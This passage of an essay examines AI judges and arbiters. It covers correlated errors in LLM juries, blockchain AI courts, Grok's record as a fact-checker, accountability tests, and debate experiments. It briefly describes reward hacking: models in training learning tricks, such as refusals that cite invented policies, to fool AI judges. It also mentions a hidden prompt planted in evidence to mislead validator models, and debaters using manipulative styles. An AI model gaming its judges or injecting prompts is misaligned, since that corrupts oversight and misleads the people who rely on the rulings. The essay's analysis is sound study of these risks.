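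m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Error correlation | 5 judges count as | 11 judges count as | 23 judges count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 2.75 | 3.03 |
| 0.7 | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

However large the panel becomes, it never counts as more than 1/r independent judges, which is 1.43 when r is 0.7.

This number describes how the votes vary, not how often the majority is right. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) converts correlation into accuracy using a model in which the judges' chance of being right differs from case to case. When the correlation is high, nearly all the judges are right on some cases and nearly all are wrong on others. If the judges are each right 80% of the time and their correlation is 0.7, the model gives a panel of five an accuracy of 80.7%, and an unlimited number of judges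 would reach only 80.9%.

### What happened when researchers tested panels

Yang and colleagues built juries by asking one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers. On LLMBar, a test where the judge must choose the better of two answers and the worse one may look attractive, the correlation between votes' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Five votes from one of these models were therefore worth about 1.02 to 1.05 independent votes. For MiniMax models the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, so five votes were worth about 1.3 to 1.4.

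The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed the votes were independent had a typical error of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on another test. Allowing for correlation reduced the typical error to less than one point.

Asking one model repeatedly is the least promising way to build a jury, since every vote comes from the same training. But Yang and colleagues found that juries of models from different families also did worse than independent judges would have. All the judges used the same prompt, which may have led different models to the same mistakes.

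Laddha and colleagues tested mixed juries on a much larger scale. Their judges were small models that received a question, the correct answer and a student model's solution, and classified the solution as right or wrong. The researchers tested all ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. The difference of 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 of the 64,824 verdicts, is smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

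If the three judges had made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the five best judges came from only two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen3. The worst of the ten juries scored 88.82%, so a developer who chose those three judges would have done better using the best judge alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that choosing judges that make different mistakes might improve accuracy more. However, this requires knowing which cases each judge gets wrong, which developers don't know when the system is in use.

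*SLMJURY* also tested group discussion, in which the judges read and criticised one another's verdicts before voting. No group beat its strongest member. The best group of different models was right 84.5% of the time, 3.3 percentage points below its strongest member alone. The researchers think a confident wrong verdict can persuade a judge to abandon a correct one, because a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the other judges little to examine.

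In tests by Yang and colleagues, a weak judge and a strong one did about as well after discussion as the strong judge did alone. Qwen3-4B and the much stronger GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% on LLMBar after discussion, 24 points above the first round, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. Anyone who knew which judge was stronger could therefore have skipped the discussion. The 24-point gain may also be partly due to a technical error. The software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and the researchers couldn't count how often this happened because they hadn't kept the original responses.

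*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks more favorable to panels, reporting that they improved results by up to 15%. However, the study measured consistency, such as whether a judge still prefers the same answer after the two answers swap places, and a panel can consistently prefer the wrong answer.

### Asking the group to think again

Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, let each agent in a group challenge the group's decision. After the agents, which all ran on Llama 3, had settled on an answer, each could accept it or propose a different one.

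Agents that saw only the answer challenged it about 20% of the time on three of the four tests. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, they challenged it about 70% of the time. When the agents could also read the group's discussion, the rate fell to about 10%, including on StrategyQA. Kaesberg concludes that the discussion helps agents understand the answer. But a persuasive discussion that led to a wrong answer could also discourage challenges. Both effects would lower the challenge rate, so the rate alone can't distinguish them.

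On average, the challenges turned more right answers into wrong ones than wrong answers into right ones. Results got worse in roughly 3% to 6% of cases on two tests and hardly changed on the other two. The agents could detect some mistakes. When Kaesberg replaced the group's answer with a deliberately wrong one from another model, the agents challenged 60% to 99% of them, depending on the test. They probably found the group's own mistakes harder to detect because their own model had produced them.

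The thesis uses a 2024 model, and newer ones may handle challenges better. Its experiments suggest that it is easier to keep agents' answers independent from the start than to restore independence later. On StrategyQA, average accuracy rose from 58.3% to 62.8% when every agent had to write its own answer before reading the others'.

### Could a mixed panel resist judge hacking?

A mixed panel should make it harder for a model in training to exploit one judge's errors. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of wrong answers. A majority vote accepts only 2.8% if their mistakes are independent, but still accepts 10% if they all make the same mistakes.

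Training can change these figures because it reinforces answers that earn more reward. If the reward is the share of three judges' votes, a trick that works on one judge earns a third of the maximum, and training can build on that trick until it fools a second judge too. A reward that requires all three votes removes this partial credit. But if each judge accepts 90% of right answers and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only 73% of right answers.

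A trick that works on every judge defeats both rules. Liu and colleagues saw refusals that cited invented policies fool gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, two different models, though both come from OpenAI. A mixed panel can remove weaknesses peculiar to one judge, but training may then teach a model to exploit the weaknesses the judges share.

### Appeals that enlarge the jury

Several blockchain services already settle disputes by vote, and some let the losing side appeal to a larger jury. Kleros, which runs on Ethereum, draws human jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens, with better odds for those who deposit more. Each appeal goes to a jury about twice the size of the previous one.

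UMA is an oracle, a service that supplies blockchain programs with facts about the outside world. It accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it in time, in which case holders of its token vote. The prediction market Polymarket uses UMA to settle contested outcomes, according to Forbes Croatia's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* ("AI agents get their own internet court").

The court in that headline replaces human voters with AI judges. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that a group of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched Internet Court on 10 July 2026. It is meant for AI agents that trade on behalf of people. For example, one agent might order a logo from another and then find that the design came from somebody else's portfolio. The agents agree on terms in advance and put the money in escrow,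 and if they disagree, an AI jury decides who gets it.

The jury consists of validators, which are computers on GenLayer's blockchain that run AI models. A dispute goes through these stages:

1. The network selects five validators at random. One of them, the leader, proposes a ruling.
2. The other validators evaluate the case independently and submit encrypted votes, so they can't copy one another.
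3. If a majority agrees, a 30-minute appeal window opens. Anyone can appeal by putting up a bond.
4. An appeal enlarges the jury to 11. Further appeals enlarge it again, to 23 if the next step follows the same pattern.
5. When the appeals end or nobody appeals in time, the ruling becomes "permanent and irreversible".

If the validators can't agree, the case may end as "Undetermined". This lets the court avoid choosing a side when the evidence is weak.

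GenLayer's pages differ on who hears an appeal. *Appeals Process* describes new validators joining the original group. They first decide whether to reopen the case, and if they do, old and new validators vote together on a new leader's ruling. The general overview describes a "fresh, larger validator set".

Keeping the original validators' votes on appeal makes a large difference when the first jury is wrong. Suppose all five original validators were wrong. The correct ruling would then win a majority of 11 only if all six newcomers were right. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance of that is only 26%. Eleven fresh validators of the same quality would have a 98.8% chance of reaching the correct ruling. If only three of the original five were wrong, the mixed group would have a 90% chance of correcting the ruling.

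In practice, the newcomers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. GenLayer cites Condorcet's theorem and relies on its validators running diverse models. Forbes Croatia reports that each of the five validators uses a different model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. But there are only a few leading model families, so a jury of 23 would probably include several copies of the same model or closely related ones. Lindsay Lin of the investment firm Dragonfly told the magazine that many language models share training data and error patterns, and that people are usually more independent.

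The same text can also mislead many models at once. Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor who advises the crypto team at Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that AI arbiters could help prediction markets because nobody can bribe them, but he warned that clever prompts or corrupted training data could manipulate the arbiters. If a party hid such a prompt in its evidence, every validator that read the evidence would receive it, however large the jury became.

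GenLayer also gives validators with larger deposits a better chance of selection, but uses a square root to limit the advantage, so a validator with four times the deposit has only twice the chance. This rule rewards splitting a deposit. Someone who divided the same money equally among four validators would have about twice the chance they would have with one, and the four might all run the same model. The minimum deposit of 42,000 GenLayer tokens per validator limits how far anyone can do this.

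Internet Court is still in beta, and GenLayer plans a public version later in 2026. One early user is Collective Memory, a social platform that asks the court whether disputed images are authentic. Albert Castellana, who heads the company that built the blockchain, says the network makes 20,000 to 25,000 decisions a day. That figure measures use, not accuracy, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of how often the rulings are right.

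### Paying voters to agree

A court that pays its voters needs a way to judge their votes. The right answer is usually unknown, so the simplest method is to reward people who vote with the majority. Kleros and UMA both do this, and voters in the minority lose some of their tokens.

Suppose a juror is 80% sure that the seller is right, but sees a 70% chance that the majority will side with the buyer. Matching the majority earns $10 and missing it costs $10. On average, a vote for the seller loses $4:

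0.3 × $10 − 0.7 × $10 = −$4.

A vote for the buyer gains $4, so the juror makes more money by voting against their own judgment.

This payment rule can still produce honest votes. If everyone expects the others to vote for the truth, the truth is also the best prediction of the majority. But because the payments reward agreement, they also support any other rule that voters expect one another to follow, such as always siding with the buyer.

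AI judges make this problem worse in one respect, because a model can predict other copies of itself very well. Suppose nearly all validators run one model that is wrong in 20% of disputes. A perfectly accurate validator would match the majority only about 80% of the time, while another copy of the common model would match it almost every time. If pay depended on matching the majority, the copy would earn more than the accurate validator. Validators would then have a reason to abandon unusual models, which are the most likely to catch a shared mistake.

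Appeals can weaken this incentive if payment depends on the final ruling, because jurors in the first round then have to predict a later jury that may know more. But the last jury has no later one to predict, so its members again have to guess one another's votes.

It is unclear how far Internet Court has this problem. GenLayer's *Validators and Validator Roles* promises rewards for "participation and correctness" but does not define correctness. According to GenLayer's page on slashing, validators lose part of their deposit for missing deadlines, not for voting in the minority. If the network judged correctness by the final majority, validators would have the same reason as Kleros jurors to predict the vote.

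### Which appeals add information?

Suppose a judge decides 100 disputes and gets 80 right. Every loser appeals to a second judge, who is also right 80% of the time, makes mistakes independently of the first, and issues the final ruling. The second judge corrects 16 of the 20 wrong rulings but wrongly reverses 16 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy stays at 80%.

Now suppose that every party who wrongly lost files an appeal, but only a quarter of those who rightly lost do. The second judge still corrects 16 rulings but overturns only four correct ones, so accuracy rises to 92%. Accuracy improves because the parties know something about their own cases and use that knowledge when they decide whether to appeal. Bonds can strengthen this effect by discouraging weak appeals. But if the second judge were an exact copy of the first and saw the same record, it would repeat every ruling.

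An appeal can also bring new evidence. In the contract dispute between Rogers and Aliant, the regulator reversed its own ruling after Rogers submitted the French version of the agreement. That version gave even a single judge good reason to change the ruling, which twenty-three judges with only the English text might well have upheld. GenLayer's published rules require an appellant to submit a request and a bond but don't mention new evidence.

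A different kind of judge can help even when the evidence is the same. If the dispute is about a computer program, running the program can expose a fault that every language model missed when reading the code. Sometimes changing the procedure is enough, even with the same judge. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar. A larger jury that reads the answers in the same order may share this bias, but a second reading in the opposite order exposes it.

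Appeals miss mistakes that nobody contests, and a loser may not notice a mistake or may be unable to afford the bond. An outside check of randomly chosen rulings would cover these cases too, if the people or tools doing the checking don't share the jury's weaknesses. For a court that is right about 80% of the time, reliable checks of 400 rulings would measure its accuracy to within about four percentage points. Those 400 rulings would be 2% or less of one day's decisions at the volume Castellana reports.

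## How does an arbiter become an unaccountable judge of truth?

Every system of appeals has a last ruling, which stands even if it is wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used two games to explain this in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In an ordinary game, an official scorer applies a scoring rule. If the scorer misses a goal, the result stands, but anyone who saw the goal can correctly say the scorer made a mistake. In the other, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer can't make a mistake because there is no rule to misapply.

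Hart thought a game with a scoring rule could turn into "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Players can put up with some bad rulings and still be playing the original game. But if the scorer keeps ignoring the rule and the players keep accepting the results, they are playing scorer's discretion, even if they don't call it that.

In chapter 5 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes explained why people accept an arbiter. He wrote that two people who disagree about an account must agree to treat some arbitrator's reason as "right reason", or they will come to blows or never settle the matter. He did not think their agreement made the arithmetic correct, and he wrote in the same passage that an account is not right just because a great many people have approved it.

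Justice Robert Jackson made a similar point about the Supreme Court in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about when federal courts may re-examine state convictions. He wrote of the justices that "we are infallible only because we are final", and that a higher court, if there were one, would reverse many of their decisions too.

An arbiter becomes an unaccountable judge of truth when people treat its rulings as settling what is true and nobody can correct them. This can happen without the arbiter seizing any power. People may keep accepting its rulings until they have no other way to decide what is true, as happens with scoring in Hart's game.

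### Five tests of accountability

An arbiter is accountable if it passes five tests:

1. Its reasons can be checked against a record. The Canadian regulator's 2006 ruling on Rogers and Aliant met this test.
2. Someone it does not control can overturn it. The regulator reversed that ruling itself, but Canada's cabinet and Federal Court of Appeal also have powers to overturn its decisions.
3. Outsiders measure its errors. They need to compare a sample of its rulings with answers they obtained in some other way.
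4. It can be replaced. The people bound by its rulings must be able to move to another arbiter at a bearable cost.
5. It does not set its own remit. If a referee may check only whether a letter arrived on time, someone else must decide whether it may also interpret the contract.

The tests overlap with an older account by the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his account as saying that an accountable institution is open about its reasoning, has to justify its decisions to others and faces consequences when it performs badly.

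None of the five tests measures whether the arbiter is usually right. An arbiter that is right 99% of the time could fail all of them, and its users would then have no way to identify the 1% of rulings it got wrong. Rost also cites the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it.

### How accurate is Grok as a fact-checker?

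The best evidence about AI arbiters in everyday use comes from the social platform X. Users can tag Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and ask whether the post is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Grok typically answered in about a minute in a sample from early 2026.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied such requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival chatbot on X. A later version of the study, cited by Wack and Warren, counted more than 1.5 million requests in English between February and September 2025. Professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

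Grok therefore matched a fact-checker's rating about as often as another fact-checker did. But when fact-checkers disagree this much, their ratings can't show how often Grok was right, so the third test is hard to apply even when outsiders try.

Other studies found clearer failures. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) reports on an investigation that found Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the conflict. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (ASL19, 2026) reports that in a later conflict, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered accurately, citing professional fact-checkers. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that leading models did poorly at detailed fact-checking even with web search, and that giving them high-quality, curated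 evidence improved results more than using better models did.

People also ask Grok questions that records can't settle. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok and found that users often treat it as an authority in heated political arguments. When one user asked which of three Nigerian politicians it would choose on competence, capacity and credibility, Grok picked Peter Obi. The user had extended the arbiter's role beyond checking facts, and Grok accepted the extension.

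### Do people believe the verdicts?

Renault and colleagues showed chatbot fact-checks to 1,592 people in the United States. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Wrong verdicts can also persuade people. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), people became less likely to believe true headlines after an AI fact-checker wrongly called them false. The model was much older than today's, but people who trust a more accurate model may be even less likely to notice its remaining mistakes.

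This deference has limits. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people had read that it was politically biased. Such distrust protects people from a biased arbiter, but it can also lead them to reject correct rulings.

### Who can change the arbiter?

Whoever operates a chatbot can change its verdicts by changing its instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to assume some information from the media was biased. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes a New York Times test that asked Grok questions from an ideology survey over time. By July 2025, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. The Decoder reported that a business version without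 the public version's instructions gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the instructions caused much of the difference.

The instructions can also change quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces several versions from a single week. One told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. But xAI wrote that instruction and could remove it, so Grok's independence still depended on its operator.

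An arbiter can also give different answers to different people. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested six AI systems with scripted users who revealed their views before asking questions. He scored the answers on climate change from 0 to 10, with 10 matching the scientific consensus. Grok averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed no views, but only 6.78 with strong skeptics. Four of the other systems gave almost the same answer to everyone. Gemma, a Google model, often declined to answer skeptics. Everyone on X can see Grok's public replies, but in private chats two people could each get a ruling in their favor.

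Timoneda also compared two Grok releases on abortion, using a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for legal access). When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users in February 2026, its answers averaged 9.2. With Grok 4.3 in July, the averages were between 3.9 and 4.7. But with refusals counted as a neutral 5, the overall averages were 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so a test based only on overall averages would have missed most of the change. Grok 3 is no longer available, so Timoneda could make the comparison only because he had saved the earlier conversations. The results don't show whether xAI intended the change.

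### Five ways the tests come to fail

An arbiter that passes all five tests today can fail them later without any change to its rules. The simplest way is for everyone to use the same arbiter. If every contract names it, a party that distrusts it has no alternative, and nobody can compare its rulings with a rival's. So far, this danger is supported mostly by argument. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Renault and colleagues found that the two chatbots gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, while in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other false. Many users also seem to have tried Grok only once. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) puts the share at 76.8%, but its sample covers only some of Grok's replies from the chatbot's first months on X and would miss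 many repeat uses.

An arbiter that summarises the evidence for others can also become hard to check. If an AI arbiter had prepared the case file on Rogers and Aliant, for example, it could have left out the French version. Chatbots can also give readers little to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence.

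There is also evidence that an operator's staff can filter what an arbiter shows. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Grok had briefly withheld results saying Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval. Users discovered this omission, but nobody appears to have measured how often summaries omit evidence that would change a verdict.

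An arbiter's rulings can shape later ones when they are used as precedents, training data or training rewards. The same mistake can then appear in several arbiters, and users may take their agreement as confirmation.

Researchers have evidence that AI systems reuse AI-written material, but not yet of the whole cycle. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) studied the encyclopedia written by xAI's model. According to a count they cite, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. They also cite a report that it stopped reviewing users' edits around April. They compared its biographies of 1,022 US politicians with Wikipedia's. The apparent political slant of the biographies varied with how conservative the politicians' voting records were, and it varied about twice as much on Grokipedia. The software that measured the slant could not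 fully separate taking a politician's side from describing their views. Koch and Posztos found no extra bias towards Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent money. They did not test whether AI systems that cite Grokipedia adopt its slant.

Even a ruling that nobody has approved can spread. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note on X that wrongly said a video of a Boston protest was from 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

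A party may have the right to appeal, but the appeal can cost more than the amount in dispute. If a party would gain D by winning and has a probability p of doing so, an appeal that costs C is worthwhile only if pD > C. With $250 at stake and a 60% chance of success, an appeal is worthwhile only if it costs less than $150. When appeals cost more than they are worth to the parties, wrong rulings stand. This argument rests on arithmetic, and cheap AI appeals could weaken it.

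There is some evidence that delay is also a problem. On X, volunteers in the Community Notes system write and rate corrections to posts. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, and only 3.3% had a visible note. The median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, by which time many readers would have moved on. Volunteers also wrote 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was not misleading, but X doesn't allow such notes to appear publicly. So if Grok wrongly calls a true post false, volunteers can't display a note defending it.

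Finally, people may stop checking. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below that estimate, though other changes at the time may have contributed. Renault and colleagues also saw a decline but say their data don't show that Grok caused it, and Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's involvement with a post did not predict later correction activity.

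AI checkers can also stop checking. In the mediation experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the judge accepted nearly every answer the two consultants agreed on. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that people could lose skills and that human review of AI-produced knowledge could disappear. This is a forecast by Google researchers, not a finding.

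Once people stop checking an arbiter, several safeguards can fail together, because nobody compares its reasons with the record, measures its errors or notices when it needs replacing. Rost makes this argument about a future AI far more capable than the people it governs. Each safeguard depends on people being able to understand what the AI is doing, so losing that ability would weaken all of them. The same could happen with a much less capable arbiter if people could check it but no longer did.

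### The case for a shared arbiter

Disputes have to end, and people often need a shared answer more than a perfect one. If two neighbors accept one surveyor's line, both can build even if the line is slightly off. If each relied on a different surveyor, they might get better measurements but not agree on where the fence should go. Rost describes a related argument by the philosopher Joseph Raz, that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Raz's argument requires people to be able to judge the authority's record, so the third test applies here too.

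An AI arbiter may also make disagreement less hostile. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that corrected misinformation. Within a day, 72% of the corrections people wrote themselves had drawn at least one personal attack, while none of those made through Grok had. The study was small, and because it did not assign the corrections at random, people may have used Grok in calmer conversations. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's posts received 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversations, so Grok's corrections may draw fewer attacks partly because people are less interested in replying to them.

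Community Notes and professional fact-checkers also leave a gap that a chatbot can fill by confirming that accurate posts are true. Wack and Warren found that, of the questioned posts Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. In a large collection of professional fact-checks, only 8% of verdicts were "true". Someone who doubts an accurate post may therefore get an answer from Grok that nobody else would have provided.

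### Could official bodies check AI for truthfulness?

*Truthful AI* (Owain Evans and colleagues, 2021) considers how society could hold AI systems to a standard of truth. It proposes that they should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. It also proposes that some institutions test systems before release and that others judge complaints about their statements afterwards. These institutions would judge the AI arbiters, so the five tests apply to them too.

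The paper warns that political interests could capture such a body and use it for censorship or propaganda. One reply is to have several competing bodies and let people choose whose standards their AI systems should meet. Suppose there are five bodies, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance that all five are captured is 0.001%, but the chance that at least one is captured is 41%. Competition therefore protects people who compare the bodies' verdicts, but not those who follow only a captured one. The risks could also be far from independent, because a government or movement might pressure all five at once.

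Evans and colleagues also suggested decentralised evaluation, with Wikipedia, open-source software and prediction markets as possible models. Critics objected that software and market predictions get tested fairly quickly, because a program crashes or an election produces a winner. Disputes about the causes of inequality may never get such a test, and a biased evaluator could go uncorrected for decades. Defenders replied that capture is a matter of degree and that most questions people ask an AI system are not politically charged.

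Competing bodies could also divide the public, with each political camp choosing an evaluator that shares its views. The partisan split between users of Grok and Perplexity suggests this is a realistic concern, although these chatbots are competing products with no official status.

### Private arbitration by machine

In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) claim that Arbitrus.ai, a system that decides contract disputes, performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Gandall is the chief executive and McLaren the chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, the company that sells the system.

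The sellers tested the system on 100 invented disputes and reported no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. These figures measure the quality of the written opinions, not how often the right side won. The evaluation also doesn't meet the third test of accountability, because the sellers ran it themselves.

The case for lower costs is more plausible, but it depends on the size of the dispute. In one example, a human arbitrator charges $500 an hour for 21 hours, or $10,500, in a case worth up to $75,000. Gandall and colleagues say Arbitrus.ai could do the same work for half that, about $5,250. This would make some disputes worth pursuing for the first time, but a customer who had lost $500 would still be better off giving up.

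They argue that private arbitration will gradually replace much of the work of public courts, because more of life is moving onto private platforms and the Federal Arbitration Act gives companies wide freedom to design their own procedures. They welcome this "Arbitration State", as they call it. US courts can set aside an arbitrator's award for reasons such as fraud or evident partiality, but generally not because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. The second test would therefore be hard to pass however well the machine worked.

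Competition between arbitration companies might satisfy the fourth test when two businesses choose an arbiter together. In a consumer contract, the seller usually chooses the arbiter, and an arbiter that wants repeat business has a reason to please the seller. Gandall and colleagues say that customers could choose the laws that bind them, but someone who has to accept a platform's terms to use it has little choice.

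Arbitrus.ai grew out of Judge.ai, Kieffaber's earlier proposal for a legal system in which people would ask an AI-powered statute whether something was legal before doing it. Its answer would match its ruling if they went ahead. Kieffaber first called these answers "advisory opinions" but now prefers "advisory orders", because an opinion implies some room for error. People would know in advance how every case would end. But if the law were whatever the machine answered, as the score is whatever the scorer says in Hart's game of scorer's discretion, nobody could ever show that the machine had misread a statute. Arbitrus.ai does not give such advance rulings, partly because they might conflict with the ban on biased arbitrators.

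## How does AI arbitration compare with human oversight?

The usual safeguard against an unaccountable AI arbiter is a person who either makes the ruling or approves one an AI system drafted. This person may be less accurate than the AI system, so the case for human oversight also depends on whether people catch mistakes the system misses and whether they can be held accountable.

### Who judges debates more accurately?

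Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave similar debates to people and to AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement paired with it was that the government paid for early research into such flights and gave up on them.

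Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, also Opus 4.5, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true. The researchers collected 507 decisions from people. The table shows the main results.

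| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
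| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-5.2's by less than six, but GPT-5.2 was still 33 points more accurate than the people afterward. Even Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell after the debate, was 21 points more accurate than they were. Carro and colleagues think most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debates gave the models little new information.

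The human participants' scores also depend on how the researchers balanced the groups. About half of each group began with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one, such as that no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound. This let the researchers see whether debate corrects false beliefs or undermines true ones, but it also means that 57.6% is not an estimate of how accurate the general public would be.

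The AI judges in the table had no such balance. When the researchers instructed the leading models to hold a true belief in half the cases and a false one in the other half, their accuracy before the debate fell to between 50% and 54%. After the debate, GPT-4o reached 60.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.1%, GPT-5.2 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 50.8%. On this measure, the people did about as well as the AI judges. However, a model told to hold a belief may only be following instructions, so this comparison isn't exact either.

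The people who read debates also started unusually low, at 41.3% accuracy. Random guessing would have raised that by almost nine points. The percentages imply that this group had 92 members, so its final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way and is not clearly better than chance.

The weighted vote, which counts each person's vote in proportion to their stated confidence, gives stronger evidence because its 65.3% accuracy is clearly above chance. The researchers calculated it by regrouping answers they had already collected, not by running a separate experiment. Letting people discuss the debate didn't help, since accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. None of the voting methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges.

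Weighting by confidence makes sense because people's confidence after a debate was some indication of whether they were right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgments were correct, compared with 74.0% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

### Can style mislead a human judge?

A debater can also win over a human judge by the way it argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side tried to exploit a known bias by giving extra weight to early information, using logical fallacies, adding jargon or writing more. This was sometimes the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the other side, so the researchers could separate the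 effect of style from the effect of being right.

On average, the style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If readers would otherwise have split evenly, that side would win about 59% of the time.

The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers also selected the debates in advance, keeping only those in which at least one of six AI judges moved towards the side using the style and none moved away. The effect might be smaller in debates not selected this way.

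The researchers told the debaters to use these styles, so the study doesn't show that debaters would learn them in training. But critics in Google DeepMind's training experiments developed a manipulative style without being told to.

Only 30% of readers could say which side had used the style. Those readers chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other readers. Readers who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. A checklist that directs judges to the evidence might therefore help, but the researchers haven't tested one.

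People were also more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% versus 41%). But there were only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves.

*Jagged Judges* found that AI judges also give way to pressure. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of pressure, so they can't show whether people or AI judges are easier to mislead.

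### What does a human arbitrator owe the parties?

A human arbitrator has duties that don't depend on accuracy. A Quebec court set these out in April 2026 in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning. An association of care providers had claimed about C$1.2 million from the province's health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because it had missed a 90-day deadline, citing court cases and legal writings that did not exist.

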